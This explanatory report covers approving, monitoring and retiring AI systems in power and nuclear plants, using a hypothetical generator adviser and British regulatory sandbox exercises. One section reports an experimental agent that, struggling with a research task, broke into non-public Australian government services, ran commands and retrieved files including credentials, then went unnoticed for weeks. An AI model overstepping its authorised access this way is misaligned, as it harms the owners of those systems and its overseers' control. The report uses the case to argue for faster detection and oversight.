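Each combination of roles creates a different problem. A designer who forgot about stolen passwords would probably also forget to test for them. An assessor who also approved the system would have to judge whether their own tests were good enough. A station manager who approved it might have a bonus tied to maintenance costs, which fall as soon as the inspections stop. If the station manager did the assessment, the crew might hesitate to report problems to the person who sets their shifts.

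Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which guides the US federal approval process, the authorizing official or a representative chooses the assessor and approves the test plan. An independent assessor must have no actual or apparent conflict of interest in the system's development or operation. When the designer fixes a weakness, the assessor retests it and adds the new result to the report but leaves the original finding in place. The designer can attach a rebuttal, which doesn't change the finding either. The director can therefore see both what went wrong and what the designer has fixed.

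A small water utility may not have four suitable people. It could exchange assessors with a neighbouring utility and give the approving role to a board member. NIST also allows organisations to assess their own systems, and the authorizing official decides how much independence each case needs, subject to any legal requirements.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a CSET policy brief on military software, describes how separation lets everyone blame someone else for delays. Programme managers blame the officials' reviews, officials blame contractors' incomplete documents, and contractors blame changing requirements. To address this, the company could put one person in charge of the timetable but give them no say in the sign-off decision.

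### When safety and security reviewers disagree

Suppose attackers have begun to exploit a flaw in the software on the adviser's server, and a patch is available. The security reviewer wants to install it tonight. The safety reviewer objects that the patch replaces a software library the model uses for its calculations, so the test results may no longer apply. A full retest would take three weeks, during which three or four faults would develop across the 30 generators.

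Both reviewers are right, and neither should overrule the other, because whoever did so would be accepting a risk outside their own field. They should first look for an option that avoids both risks. The company can switch the adviser off, install the patch and return to monthly inspections until the retest is complete. For the version that changes the generator's load, operators would set the load by hand. This takes some extra labour, but it avoids running with a known security hole or an untested model.

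Engineers may also be able to shorten the retest by running the patched adviser on all the stored test cases the same day and comparing the scores. If every score matches, the earlier accuracy results probably still hold, and the assessor can concentrate on what else the patch could have changed, such as response times, restarts and network connections. NIST recommends a similar approach for its own approvals, in which assessors examine only the controls affected by a significant change and reuse earlier results where they can.

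If the reviewers still disagree, the director should decide, with both opinions in writing. The company needs to set a deadline beforehand, perhaps four hours for a flaw that attackers are already using, and a default in case nobody can reach the director. The default for the adviser should be to switch it off.

Staff have to improvise when rules require a review of "significant" changes without defining the word precisely. Carroll describes a hypothetical programme manager in this position, who can install updates and ask forgiveness later, or hold them for months while users go without the fixes.

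### The US authorization to operate

The federal authorization to operate is the best documented model for this kind of decision. US government policy requires federal agencies to follow NIST's framework, but its use is voluntary for other organisations, so it doesn't generally bind private utilities. There are exceptions. For example, the DoD guide on AI systems also covers systems that a contractor runs on the department's behalf.

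The official decides on the basis of a package of documents. The last column of the table gives illustrative examples for the adviser.

| Document | Content | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | The main points of the package | The proposed use, the worst weakness and the assessor's recommendation |
| Security and privacy plans | The protections as the team actually installed them, including departures from the design | The firewall rules, with a note that the data diode came from a different manufacturer |
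| Assessment reports | The assessor's findings and recommendations | The red team altered one reading without detection |
| Plan of action and milestones | Weaknesses to fix, with tasks, resources and dates | The database manager will remove contractors' editing rights by 31 March |

The official can ask for more documents and question the assessor and the designer. Before deciding, the official consults whoever is responsible for risk across the organisation, because a weakness in one system may affect others.

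Either the team fixes a weakness, with any outstanding work going into the plan, or the official accepts it as residual risk. An accepted weakness needs no entry in the plan, but it stays in the assessor's report and the team continues to monitor it. A director should ask whether each weakness is being fixed or has been accepted, because a company can easily leave one in the plan for years without fixing it or admitting that it has accepted the risk.

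The official can authorise an organisation to operate a system, to use one already authorised elsewhere, or to provide shared protections such as a company-wide firewall, and can refuse any of these. An authorisation comes with terms and conditions that the system's owner must acknowledge and carry out, and NIST has no separate category for conditional approval. Authorisations normally have an expiry date, but an organisation can drop it if its continuous monitoring is good enough to support regular reviews.

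When several sites use identical systems, one official can approve the common version, and an official at each site then accepts the risk of using it there. A company with generators at five stations could have a central team test version 2.3 of the adviser once, and have each station check its own sensors, temperatures and staff. This approach works only if the installations are alike.

The US Department of Defense applies the same process to AI. Teams can adapt the security controls to an AI system, but they can't skip steps or accept unmanageable risks. They must document each departure from the standard controls and track any security risk it creates until they have dealt with it.

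A power company would need to add the safety case, the trip tests and the staff trials to the package, because the federal process focuses on security and privacy. The company could start from the system plan templates that NIST released in June 2026.

### Management of change in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries use a related procedure called management of change. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it for processes that involve large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected staff before start-up. The rule may not apply to a generator, but a power company can consider the same points.

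Management of change may catch things that an authorization process misses, because it covers the plant, including its procedures, while an authorization covers a computer system and its surroundings. If the maintenance manager proposed to cancel the monthly inspections, the proposal would start a management-of-change review even though the adviser's software had not changed. An official responsible only for the security of the adviser's server might never hear of the proposal.

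OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one, from its change-management procedures. A retrained model can look like a replacement in kind because it has the same name, server and screens, but it may miss faults that the old model caught. The company should therefore treat retraining as a change.

Under management of change, OSHA leaves the employer to decide who authorises what, so six people may sign a form without any of them accepting the whole risk. A power company could therefore use its change procedure to identify what needs a decision and the federal model to determine who makes it.

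CISA also suggests putting the recommendations of advisory AI systems through a plant's existing change process. For example, if a system's results led someone to propose less frequent oil changes, an engineer would submit the proposal as a change request and give the reasons.

### A one-page approval record

The record below is illustrative and covers the limited-use stage. The detailed evidence stays in the package.

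| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved for limited use, with conditions |
| System | Generator adviser, version 2.3, with the model file's hash |
| Permitted use | Planners may use its warnings to schedule inspections of generator A. Routine inspections move from monthly to every two months. |
| Not permitted | Changing the load, issuing work orders or reducing inspections of any other generator |
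| Operating limits | Air temperature below 35°C and all sensors working. Outside these limits, the crew inspects monthly. |
| Evidence relied on | Safety case, issue 4; timely warnings of 19 out of 20 failures in new records; 57 out of 60 faults caught in shadow running; trip tests; the assessor's report, including a retest with a contractor's login |
| Residual risks accepted | The adviser missed 5% of faults in shadow running, and the true rate could be about 12%. The trip protects the crew from faults that raise vibration but does not save the bearing. An employee with access to both sensors could falsify both. |
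| Conditions | The server stays off the internet until the IT manager installs an overdue update, by 31 March. The station manager holds a drill without the adviser by 31 May. Nobody changes the software without a retest and the director's agreement. |
| Objection | The safety reviewer wanted monthly inspections to continue for another six months. The director limited the change to one generator instead. |
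| Roles | Designer: in-house reliability team. Assessor: engineer from another power company. Risk owner: station manager. |
| Expiry | 31 August 2028. Without a new signature, the adviser returns to shadow running and monthly inspections resume. |
| Signed | Helen Marsh, operations director, 1 March 2028 |

Without the entry on permitted use, a planner at another station could install the same software and believe that the director had approved it.

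Each condition needs an owner, and a date if it involves a task, so that someone notices when it hasn't been met. The director shouldn't use a condition to postpone essential safety evidence. The overdue update can wait while the server is isolated, but testing the trip can't, because the crew would be relying on untested protection until the test was done.

The objection is on the record because the safety reviewer may turn out to be right. If generator A breaks down between inspections, an investigator can see that the director knew of the concern and how she answered it. Tan points out that a record that a person accepted the work does not by itself show that the work is correct.

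The director should record refusals too, with the reasons and what would change the decision. Writing "The test records contain no electrical faults" instead of "The evidence is insufficient" lets the designer know what to collect, and makes it harder to resubmit the same package to a new director two years later.

### Adding an ethical review

Pittman and Schaefer criticise the federal process for centring on security. During their consulting work, they designed an assessment instrument that adds principles of ethical and responsible AI to the authorization decision, since ethics, unlike security, has no standard evaluation framework. They also discuss good practice and mistakes that decision-makers might make, and hope to add continuous monitoring and new ethical measures in a later version.

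The case study comes from the instrument's designers, so it is better evidence that such reviews are possible than that they improve decisions.

An ethical review of the adviser might cover who can see how often each planner overrides a warning. If managers used those figures in pay reviews, planners might stop overriding warnings they believed were false. Neither an accuracy test nor a penetration test would reveal this. But an overall ethics score with no agreed measure behind it could easily become another subjective hurdle. A few specific questions whose answers the assessor can check would be more useful, such as whether the company has barred managers from using override records in pay reviews.

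### Is the process too slow?

Carroll argues that the federal process is slow and often produces "compliance theater", meaning checklists completed without real understanding of the risks. An official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Assessors routinely ask for physical hardware documents that make no sense for cloud systems. Packages that look familiar are approved more easily, however secure the system is. Officials also have a reason to delay, because they could be blamed for a breach but aren't held accountable for the consequences of waiting.

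It is unclear how slow the process is. Carroll searched public and internal government sources and found no baseline figures for the whole process or any stage of it. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, but a maximum is a poor guide to how long a typical project takes. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to portals.

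Practitioners' accounts suggest that first-time applicants lose much of their time before the assessment starts, while they look for an official with the right authority and find out what that official wants. If so, removing the named signatory would leave much of the delay in place, and clearer requirements would probably help more. Queues for the official's decision are also a problem, which a larger staff or a deadline would help to reduce.

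Congress's defence authorization act for 2026 requires deadlines, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal against them, but its effect isn't yet known. Carroll would also publish the most important controls in advance and, once a system meets them, replace the rest of the checklist with continuous automated attacks by AI testers. But Carroll rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, to skip assessment before authorization, because a financial penalty can't undo a leak of sensitive data. The same objection applies to injuries at a power station.

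The argument for having a named person sign off is that a director who will have to answer for an accident has a strong reason to question the maintenance crew, and can refuse a system that everyone else wants to launch. It is hard to measure how many accidents this prevents. The benefit disappears if the director has no real power to refuse, or signs 200 approvals a year, nearly one every working day. Delegating approval of minor systems would give the director more time for the dangerous ones.

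A power company should find it easier than the military to keep the process short. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different procedures and paperwork. A company with one director can publish a single set of requirements, set a deadline for each stage and measure how long its decisions take.

The company should also calculate what delay costs. Suppose the adviser would prevent one $200,000 breakdown per generator each year. Across 30 generators, each month of delay costs $500,000, and the year of shadow running costs $6 million. That is a good reason to look for a cheaper test, such as showing planners the warnings on half of the generators while monthly inspections continue on all of them. The other half would still produce about 30 faults for a blind test, though the director would have to set a new limit on missed faults. When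 the director sends a package back, the record should list the cost of waiting beside the missing evidence.

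## When does an approval stop being valid?

The director's approval covers one configuration of the generator adviser in one setting. It stops being valid when either changes so much that the evidence no longer applies, which can happen long before the expiry date. US federal approvals work similarly. Carroll explains that an authorization to operate covers people, processes and technology together, for a particular mission. The same software needs a separate authorization for a different mission, though programme managers often assume that another programme's approval covers them too.

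### Which changes matter?

The company can use the safety case to sort changes. If a change affects none of the claims, a note in the log is enough. If it weakens the evidence for any claim, the designer repeats the relevant tests and the director confirms that the approval still stands. If it alters the permitted use, the operating limits or the residual risk, the director has to decide again whether to approve the system. The table gives illustrative examples for the adviser and for the language model that summarises its warnings.

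| What changes | A note is enough | Partial retest | New approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider renames version 2.3, and the file's hash stays the same | The provider retrains the model on newer records from the same generators | A new model gives 90 days' notice, and planners want to inspect less often |
| Prompt or tools | An engineer moves the summary tool's prompt to another folder | An engineer rewords the prompt | The summary tool gains the power to issue work orders |
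| Data sources | The crew replaces a sensor with an identical one | A firmware update changes how the sensors filter vibration | Readings start to come through the provider's cloud |
| Permissions | The IT manager deletes a former planner's account | A new contractor gets a login to the sensor database | The provider asks for permanent remote access |
| Plant | The crew fits a bearing of the same type | The crew fits a new type of bearing | The generator goes from steady running to daily starts and stops |
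| Staff | One trained planner replaces another | Half of the planners are new | The company disbands the inspection team |
| Threats | A security warning concerns software the plant doesn't use | Attackers start using a new tool against similar networks | Attackers at another plant falsify the trip's sensor as well as the main one |

A partial retest can still be a lot of work. For a retrained model, the designer has to repeat all the accuracy tests and test the model together with its guard, but can reuse the review of the firewall rules.

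Prompts are easy to overlook because an engineer can reword one in a minute without touching the model. *FD 0080 Foundation AI Guidance*, from the US federal health agency CMS, recommends that teams version, store and review production prompts and measure their performance over time. The power company could record the prompt's version in the approval, next to the model's hash.

The designer has an incentive to call every change minor, so someone outside the design team should classify each change. That person should compare the changed system with the configuration the director signed, not with the previous month's version. If each monthly retraining lowered the detection rate by one percentage point, no single update would look serious, but after a year the rate would have fallen from 95% to 83%.

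A change can also affect other systems. For instance, if a parts-ordering agent reads the adviser's warnings, a new version of the adviser changes the agent's input. CISA wants operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them.

### What to monitor

The company has to detect some changes from its own records, because nobody files a change request when summers get hotter or planners stop reading the warnings. The triggers in the table are examples, and any of them should lead to a review.

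| Signal | Trigger for a review | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against later outcomes | Three or more missed faults in a quarter | Recent problems, because outcomes take at least 30 days |
| Input drift | A weekly average outside its usual range | A new type of fault that leaves the readings looking normal |
| Overrides | Planners dismiss more than half of the warnings, or none in six months | Whether the planners were right |
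| Guard activations | The trip stops a generator that the adviser rated healthy | A trip that has itself failed |
| Access logs | An account edits past readings | An intruder who uses a valid login in an ordinary way |

CISA also suggests checking the system's predictions for outliers, and holding regular reviews with vendors, operators and the governance board.

Logs are useful only if someone can interpret them. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says few utilities could trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. This is one person's view, but a director could easily check whether it applies by having the assessor pick a warning from six months ago and ask the staff to find the readings behind it, the model version that produced it and what the planner did next.

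### A drift check with numbers

Suppose the adviser is in full use on 30 generators. On 1 March a firmware update makes every vibration sensor filter out more of the signal, and nobody tells the director. Worn bearings now look healthier, so the adviser's detection rate falls from 95% to 80%.

A check on the inputs would find this quickly. Over the past year, generator A's weekly average vibration had a mean of 2.0 mm per second and a standard deviation of 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm when a weekly average is more than three standard deviations from the mean, meaning below 1.7 or above 2.3. In the first week of March the average is 1.6, so the alarm comes by 8 March.

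If the weekly averages follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them will fall outside these limits by chance. Thirty generators produce 1,560 weekly averages a year, so the company can expect about four false alarms. If it checked 100 readings on each generator, it could expect about 420. The designer therefore has to choose the few readings that matter most or set wider limits.

Checking outcomes takes much longer. The adviser is supposed to give at least 30 days' notice, so a failure in mid-March tests a rating from mid-February, before the update. Only failures from 31 March onwards test ratings based on the new readings. The fleet has about 15 faults a quarter, and the first full quarter of relevant results ends on 30 June, four months after the update.

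Even then, the result may mislead. With a detection rate of 95%, the chance of three or more misses in 15 faults is only about 4%, so the trigger rarely gives a false alarm. At 80%, the chance is about 60%, so the check has about a 40% chance of missing the problem.

An early score can also look too good. The crew can confirm a correct warning within days by opening the machine, but a missed fault may stay hidden until the part breaks. The company should leave ratings less than 30 days old out of the score and spot-check the older ones for hidden faults.

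Input drift is a good reason to compare the readings with the trip's own sensor, and to inspect the machines monthly until engineers find the cause. It doesn't prove that the adviser has become less accurate, because the average would also fall if the generator ran at a lower load for a week.

### How long can a problem go unnoticed?

An incident in Australia shows that a problem can go unnoticed for weeks, even at the company that runs the AI. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without all the safeguards of its public products. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures and discovered a way into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, where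 it ran commands and retrieved internal files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models accessed government websites without authorisation. It has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

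| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the statistics service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

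By OpenAI's account, it took about eight weeks to notice the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of old runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review also identified activity at three other Australian bodies. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. On 1 October OpenAI told New South Wales about another June incident, in which an agent entered a parks service application containing historical fire data, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026).

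None of these bodies had deployed the agent, and the sites held information rather than controlling machinery, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an approved agent in a power station would misbehave. They are better evidence of how long a problem can go unnoticed. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026) points out that a utility usually has less visibility into a vendor-controlled agent than the developer has. If the developer can take eight weeks to notice a problem, the utility shouldn't assume that the vendor will notice one sooner.

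Faster detection also limits how much damage an agent can do. If a parts-ordering agent can place ten orders a day of up to $5,000 each without approval, it could waste $2.7 million in 54 days. With a weekly review, it could waste at most $350,000 before someone looked.

The director can make detection time an acceptance criterion. Without warning the security team, a tester could use the agent's account to try to open a forbidden file and measure how long a person takes to respond. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). If a provider offers a similar assurance, the operator should ask for a demonstration of the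 alarm.

### Three ways to keep an approval current

The simplest way to end an approval is a fixed expiry date. If nobody signs again, the monthly inspections resume, so forgetting to renew is safe. But the date is not tied to events at the plant. The firmware update on 1 March could come a day after the director renewed the approval. A director with many renewals due may also sign them without looking closely.

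Continuous authorization replaces the periodic decision with constant monitoring. Carroll dates the US reforms that introduced it to around 2013, when officials recognised that the existing process assessed a system only at one point in time. The main weakness of continuous authorization for a power plant is that automatic monitoring covers only what a computer can measure. It can count missing patches every hour without ever detecting that the crew has stopped inspecting machines. The director may also never have a set occasion to ask whether the company still needs the adviser.

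Carroll suggests rules that would automatically remove systems whose owners fail to fix known vulnerabilities. That would work for the adviser, because planners can return to inspections. But automatically removing the version that changes the generator's load could be dangerous unless it first handed control to an operator.

The director can also agree to some changes in advance. For example, the approval might allow the provider to retrain the model every month on records from the same sensors, provided each version passes a fixed set of tests. This saves a lot of time, but repeated testing gives bad models more chances to pass. If a model that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests 12 such models in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. The developers may also start tuning the model to the tests. The company should therefore add new test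 cases regularly and limit how many versions it accepts before a full review.

These methods work best together. For the adviser, the director could approve routine retraining in advance, rely on monitoring between reviews, and keep an expiry date in case both fail.

### What regulators have asked utilities to report

A regulator can't tell whether utilities' approvals are current until it knows which AI systems they run. On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. The Commission was concerned about a "growing dependency" on AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

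Ampyx Cyber describes two filings that utilities had to make by 16 November unless the Commission's Secretary granted an extension. In the first, they had to describe each AI system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. In the second, they had to disclose how they govern their AI, including testing before deployment, procedures for human oversight and the ability to override the system. There appears to be no public account yet of what the utilities filed.

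The inventory may also go out of date quickly. At the session where the Commission adopted the order, a staff member called it "step zero" and planned to propose that utilities update their inventories as new uses emerge. The order itself requires only the two initial filings, although the Commission's chair said that utilities would report twice a year.

Regular updates could still miss an important change. The adviser's entry might read "predicts generator failures; planners review every warning", which would still be true after the company cancelled its monthly inspections. The entry would be more useful if it also gave the approved version, the expiry date and the safeguards the approval depends on.

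Arizona is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 one of its utility commissioners opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI, and the commission scheduled a workshop for 21 October.

### Suspension and incident reporting

Anyone on shift should be able to suspend the adviser, but only the director should be able to reinstate it. An unnecessary suspension costs the company some inspections, while a delayed one could cost someone an injury. CISA wants operators' incident response and safety procedures to cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary failures, including how to bypass or replace it. An illustrative procedure for the adviser might be:

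1. Return to fixed inspections, starting with the machines that have gone longest without one.
2. Save copies of the model, the settings and the logs before anyone restarts or updates the server.
3. Find the last date on which the adviser was working properly, and inspect every machine it has rated healthy since then.
4. Tell the director, the provider and any authority that the law requires the company to notify.

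The third step is the easiest to forget, but it is needed because switching off the adviser doesn't correct decisions that planners have already based on its advice. In the firmware example, this step covers one week of ratings if the input check detects the problem and four months if the outcome check does.

The Australian case also shows how a report can be delayed. OpenAI held off because it wanted to investigate and give a full account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its first notice to an address for public tip-offs, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the four bodies heard on 10 September, one on 18 September and the last on 24 September.

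The first notice was also unreliable. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. A power company should therefore report early, mark its first account as provisional and correct it as the investigation continues. Meanwhile, staff should change any password the AI could have reached, even if the first notice says none were taken. The company should also exchange names and telephone numbers with the provider before any incident.

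### Return to service

The director should reinstate the adviser only after engineers have found the cause, fixed it and repeated the affected tests. If the adviser starts working again by itself, the fault could return. CISA advises operators to maintain a known good state and to decide in advance when to restore a system from a backup. After an attack, the backup has to predate the tampering, or the company may reinstall the poisoned model.

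A short trial can't replace the search for a cause. In a month of shadow running, the fleet would have about five faults. Even if the adviser caught all five, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the detection rate was above about 55%. The stored test cases provide much more evidence if the sensors now produce the same kind of readings as before. The assessor should confirm that they do, and the director should record why the adviser is going back into use.

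### Retirement

The company may retire the adviser because the provider ends support, a better product appears or the generator closes. If the generator is staying in service, the maintenance manager should restart fixed inspections before anyone switches the adviser off. The inventory shows which other systems use the adviser's warnings, such as the parts-ordering agent, which might otherwise interpret a lack of warnings as meaning that no machine needs parts.

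The IT manager then deletes the adviser's accounts and firewall rules and removes the provider's remote access. The provider should return or delete the plant's data as far as the contract requires, though traces may remain in any model trained on it. The company should keep the final model file, the logs and the approval record for as long as someone might need to investigate an old failure. It should store them offline, because a retired server left on the network no longer gets updates and probably has nobody monitoring it.

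## What happened when nuclear operators and regulators tested this approach?

In 2023 and again in 2025–26, British nuclear operators and regulators rehearsed the kind of argument that the generator adviser's designer would have to make. They outlined assurance cases for AI systems proposed by industry and looked for points where the evidence would be insufficient. Neither exercise led to a decision on a working system.

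### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety and security at Britain's nuclear sites. The law mostly sets goals for a site's operator and lets it choose how to meet them. In its safety case, the operator has to show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means taking every measure that would reduce the risk, unless the cost and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, an operator would normally have to fit a £3,000 sensor that prevents a likely injury, but it wouldn't have to spend £10 million to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

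The remaining risk must also be tolerable. In its report on the second exercise, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR accepts that a new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty, for example because AI can fail in unfamiliar ways. It expects operators to keep the resulting risk tolerable and ALARP, and suggests extra protection during commissioning and early operation where necessary.

ALARP applies to the decision to use AI as well as to the design. The operator has to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the plant. The comparison could eventually favour AI, because ONR says new techniques may in time become recognised good practice in some circumstances.

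A regulatory sandbox lets operators and regulators discuss a proposal before anyone asks for permission. Operators learn what evidence a regulator would want, and regulators learn about the technology. A separate team later assesses any real application, and the discussions don't bind the inspectors on that team.

### The 2023 pilot

ONR and the Environment Agency ran the first exercise over eight months and described it in *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, produced the mock assurance cases with industry funding. The cases started from a simple outline, whose top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Three claims supported it: the requirements are well enough defined, the system meets them at first, and it will meet them in the future. The outline also needed a claim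 that meeting the requirements makes a system safe enough. An overlooked hazard, such as the adviser's missed failures, would defeat that claim.

One application was a glovebox in which robotic arms would process highly radioactive material that technicians now handle themselves. In one version, a person steers the arms remotely and the AI gives feedback through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI carries out whole tasks while a person supervises from a distance.

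The participants considered giving the AI a failure rate but thought this was impossible at present, a view the British, Canadian and US regulators repeated in 2024. They also feared that a number would encourage the wrong behaviour. They recommended setting the AI's probability of failure to 1 wherever a failure would be serious, which means assuming that it will fail.

The safety argument then depended mainly on the container. If it can withstand the greatest force the arms could exert in any foreseeable fault, a wrong movement shouldn't break it. Engineers could also limit the arms' force, or have a conventional system check each movement. The AI might still do harm without breaking anything, for instance by creating more radioactive dust than expected, so the participants suggested monitoring for such effects.

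The other application would help find defects in a plant's structures before they cause a failure. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, detect around 90% of defects. The AI could recommend places to inspect, or it could decide which places need no inspection. One mistake in the second role could leave a defect unexamined for years.

The participants wanted a panel of experts to remain in charge of important decisions, perhaps with one member representing the AI's output. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument for the structures most important to safety. The table shows the results for the three supporting claims in both applications.

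| Claim | What could support it | Where it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are well enough defined | A stated purpose, functions and operating conditions, as for other equipment | The AI may have unintended effects that nobody thought to rule out |
| The system meets them at first | Tests of the whole system, with protection that works when the AI fails | Nobody could give the AI a failure rate, and factory tests might not match the site's lighting or temperature |
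| The system meets them in the future | A locked model, controlled changes and separate monitoring for drift | A model that keeps learning is unlikely to be justifiable for safety, and there may be no good practice for maintaining and testing AI |

The argument was strongest where safety didn't depend on the AI. A glovebox can contain the effects of an AI error, but an inspection tool is harder to protect because containment doesn't help find a crack that nobody looked for. These conclusions came from discussions among about 15 people at a time, so they reflect what experts expected rather than how a real system performed.

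### The 2025–26 project

ONR led the second exercise from September 2025 to March 2026 with three other regulators: the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The operators were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station. According to ONR's announcement, more than 20 people from ten organisations took part. The participants also studied AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning.

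The project covered two uses of AI, inspecting welds and characterising nuclear waste. Each model would learn from labelled pictures or video and stay fixed after training. The table summarises the applications that ONR describes.

| Application | What the AI would do | Performance | Other check | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld radiographs | Find defects and decide which need action | Target: detect 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews samples of the AI's decisions | About £20 million for a typical new-build project |
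| Radioactive sludge | Judge from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is, and advise how far to fill a container | Preliminary target: at least two drops right in every set of three | Qualified staff decide how far to fill it | £100 million to £500 million |
| Mixed solid waste | Identify particular items by sight | About 80% detected so far | A gamma detector checks the items the AI identifies | More than £400 million |

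The target for welds is the industry's current standard, so the AI could meet it without making the welds any safer. Suppose a set of radiographs contains 1,000 defects that need action. A radiographer who detects 90% of them misses 100, and so does an AI that performs equally well. If a radiographer then reviewed one in ten of the films the AI had cleared, they would see about ten of the missed defects and catch nine, leaving 91. If the radiographer instead read every film and the two made independent mistakes, only about ten would remain, but the company would save little labour.

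The developers also trained and tested the weld models only on images of defects, so the test can't measure how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

The waste-sorting example also has a gap. The current manual process sends no items to the wrong place, and the operator wants to keep it that way. But if the gamma detector checks only the items the AI identifies, it can correct false alarms but not misses. With a detection rate of 80%, the AI would miss 200 of every 1,000 items it should find. The operator would also need to scan the items the AI doesn't identify, or find another way to catch the misses.

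#### Competence and suppliers

The participants concluded that operators and regulators need people who understand both AI and the task it is used for. A neural network expert may not know which weld defects are dangerous, and a radiographer may not know why a model misses them. Operators that buy AI also need to know enough to question the supplier. ONR says this knowledge is currently limited in the nuclear sector. The operator remains legally accountable even if the supplier withholds evidence.

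ONR also wants safety cases to cover the loss of staff skills, in the long term as well as at launch.

#### Assurance and safety cases

For now, each application will probably need its own set of evidence. Models that do a single task are easier to assess, because a person can look at a radiograph and see whether the AI has marked a real defect. But good welding produces few defects to train the model on. The designer has to decide early whether to use artificial images or images from elsewhere, and whether those images resemble the plant's own welds closely enough.

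According to ONR, existing risk assessment methods still work for systems that contain AI, but they are harder to apply when nobody can fully specify what the AI should do. An operator that moves a model to a new use has to reassess it, although lessons from the first use may speed this up.

In some of the examples, other steps in the work would partly compensate for the AI's mistakes. This made the safety case easier to make, but it also means the project didn't test the hardest uses of AI.

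#### What the finding means

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it did not approve a working system. ONR had limited information, and one of the examples, the sludge tool, didn't yet have a training dataset. Whether any of the systems is acceptable will depend on its detailed design and use. ONR plans to review progress with its partners in early 2027.

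In its announcement, ONR says the project demonstrated that operators can safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under the existing rules. That claim is stronger than the report's, and workshops can't demonstrate it. The project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, which is a reason to rely on the report's more careful wording.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached a similar conclusion about its own rules. Its October 2024 review of more than 500 regulatory guides found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. Both findings remove a possible obstacle, but an operator can't use them to determine whether its own system would pass.

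### Adelard's two reports

ONR also commissioned two research reports. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software. British nuclear regulators usually expect evidence that the developers of safety software followed good practice throughout and that independent experts have thoroughly examined the result. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for AI. Good practice is still changing, and developers can't trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained model. Independent testers can try many inputs, but the model may behave unpredictably on inputs between the ones they tried.

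Adelard still thinks the use of AI can be ALARP if the wider system tolerates the AI's failures, or detects them and recovers, and if the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The benefits fall into three groups, each with its own difficulty:

- **New functions.** AI may do something that no person or conventional program can, such as finding patterns in huge sets of plant data. But then nothing else can take over when it fails, and staff may find its errors hard to recognise.
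- **Better performance.** AI may do an existing job faster or more accurately. A small improvement in a few situations is unlikely to justify new ways of failing.
- **Automation.** AI may keep people away from radiation. This is a strong argument if its failures are harmless, but a weak one if workers have to enter a more dangerous area to put them right.

The second report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades risk by how much a failure would affect safety and how easily someone would notice it.

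| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard lists maintenance prediction among the uses that could pose minimal safety risk. The generator adviser would fit that description while monthly inspections continue, but its risk grade would rise to medium or high if its warnings replaced the inspections. The grades don't account for how often the AI fails, because Adelard considers that hard to determine.

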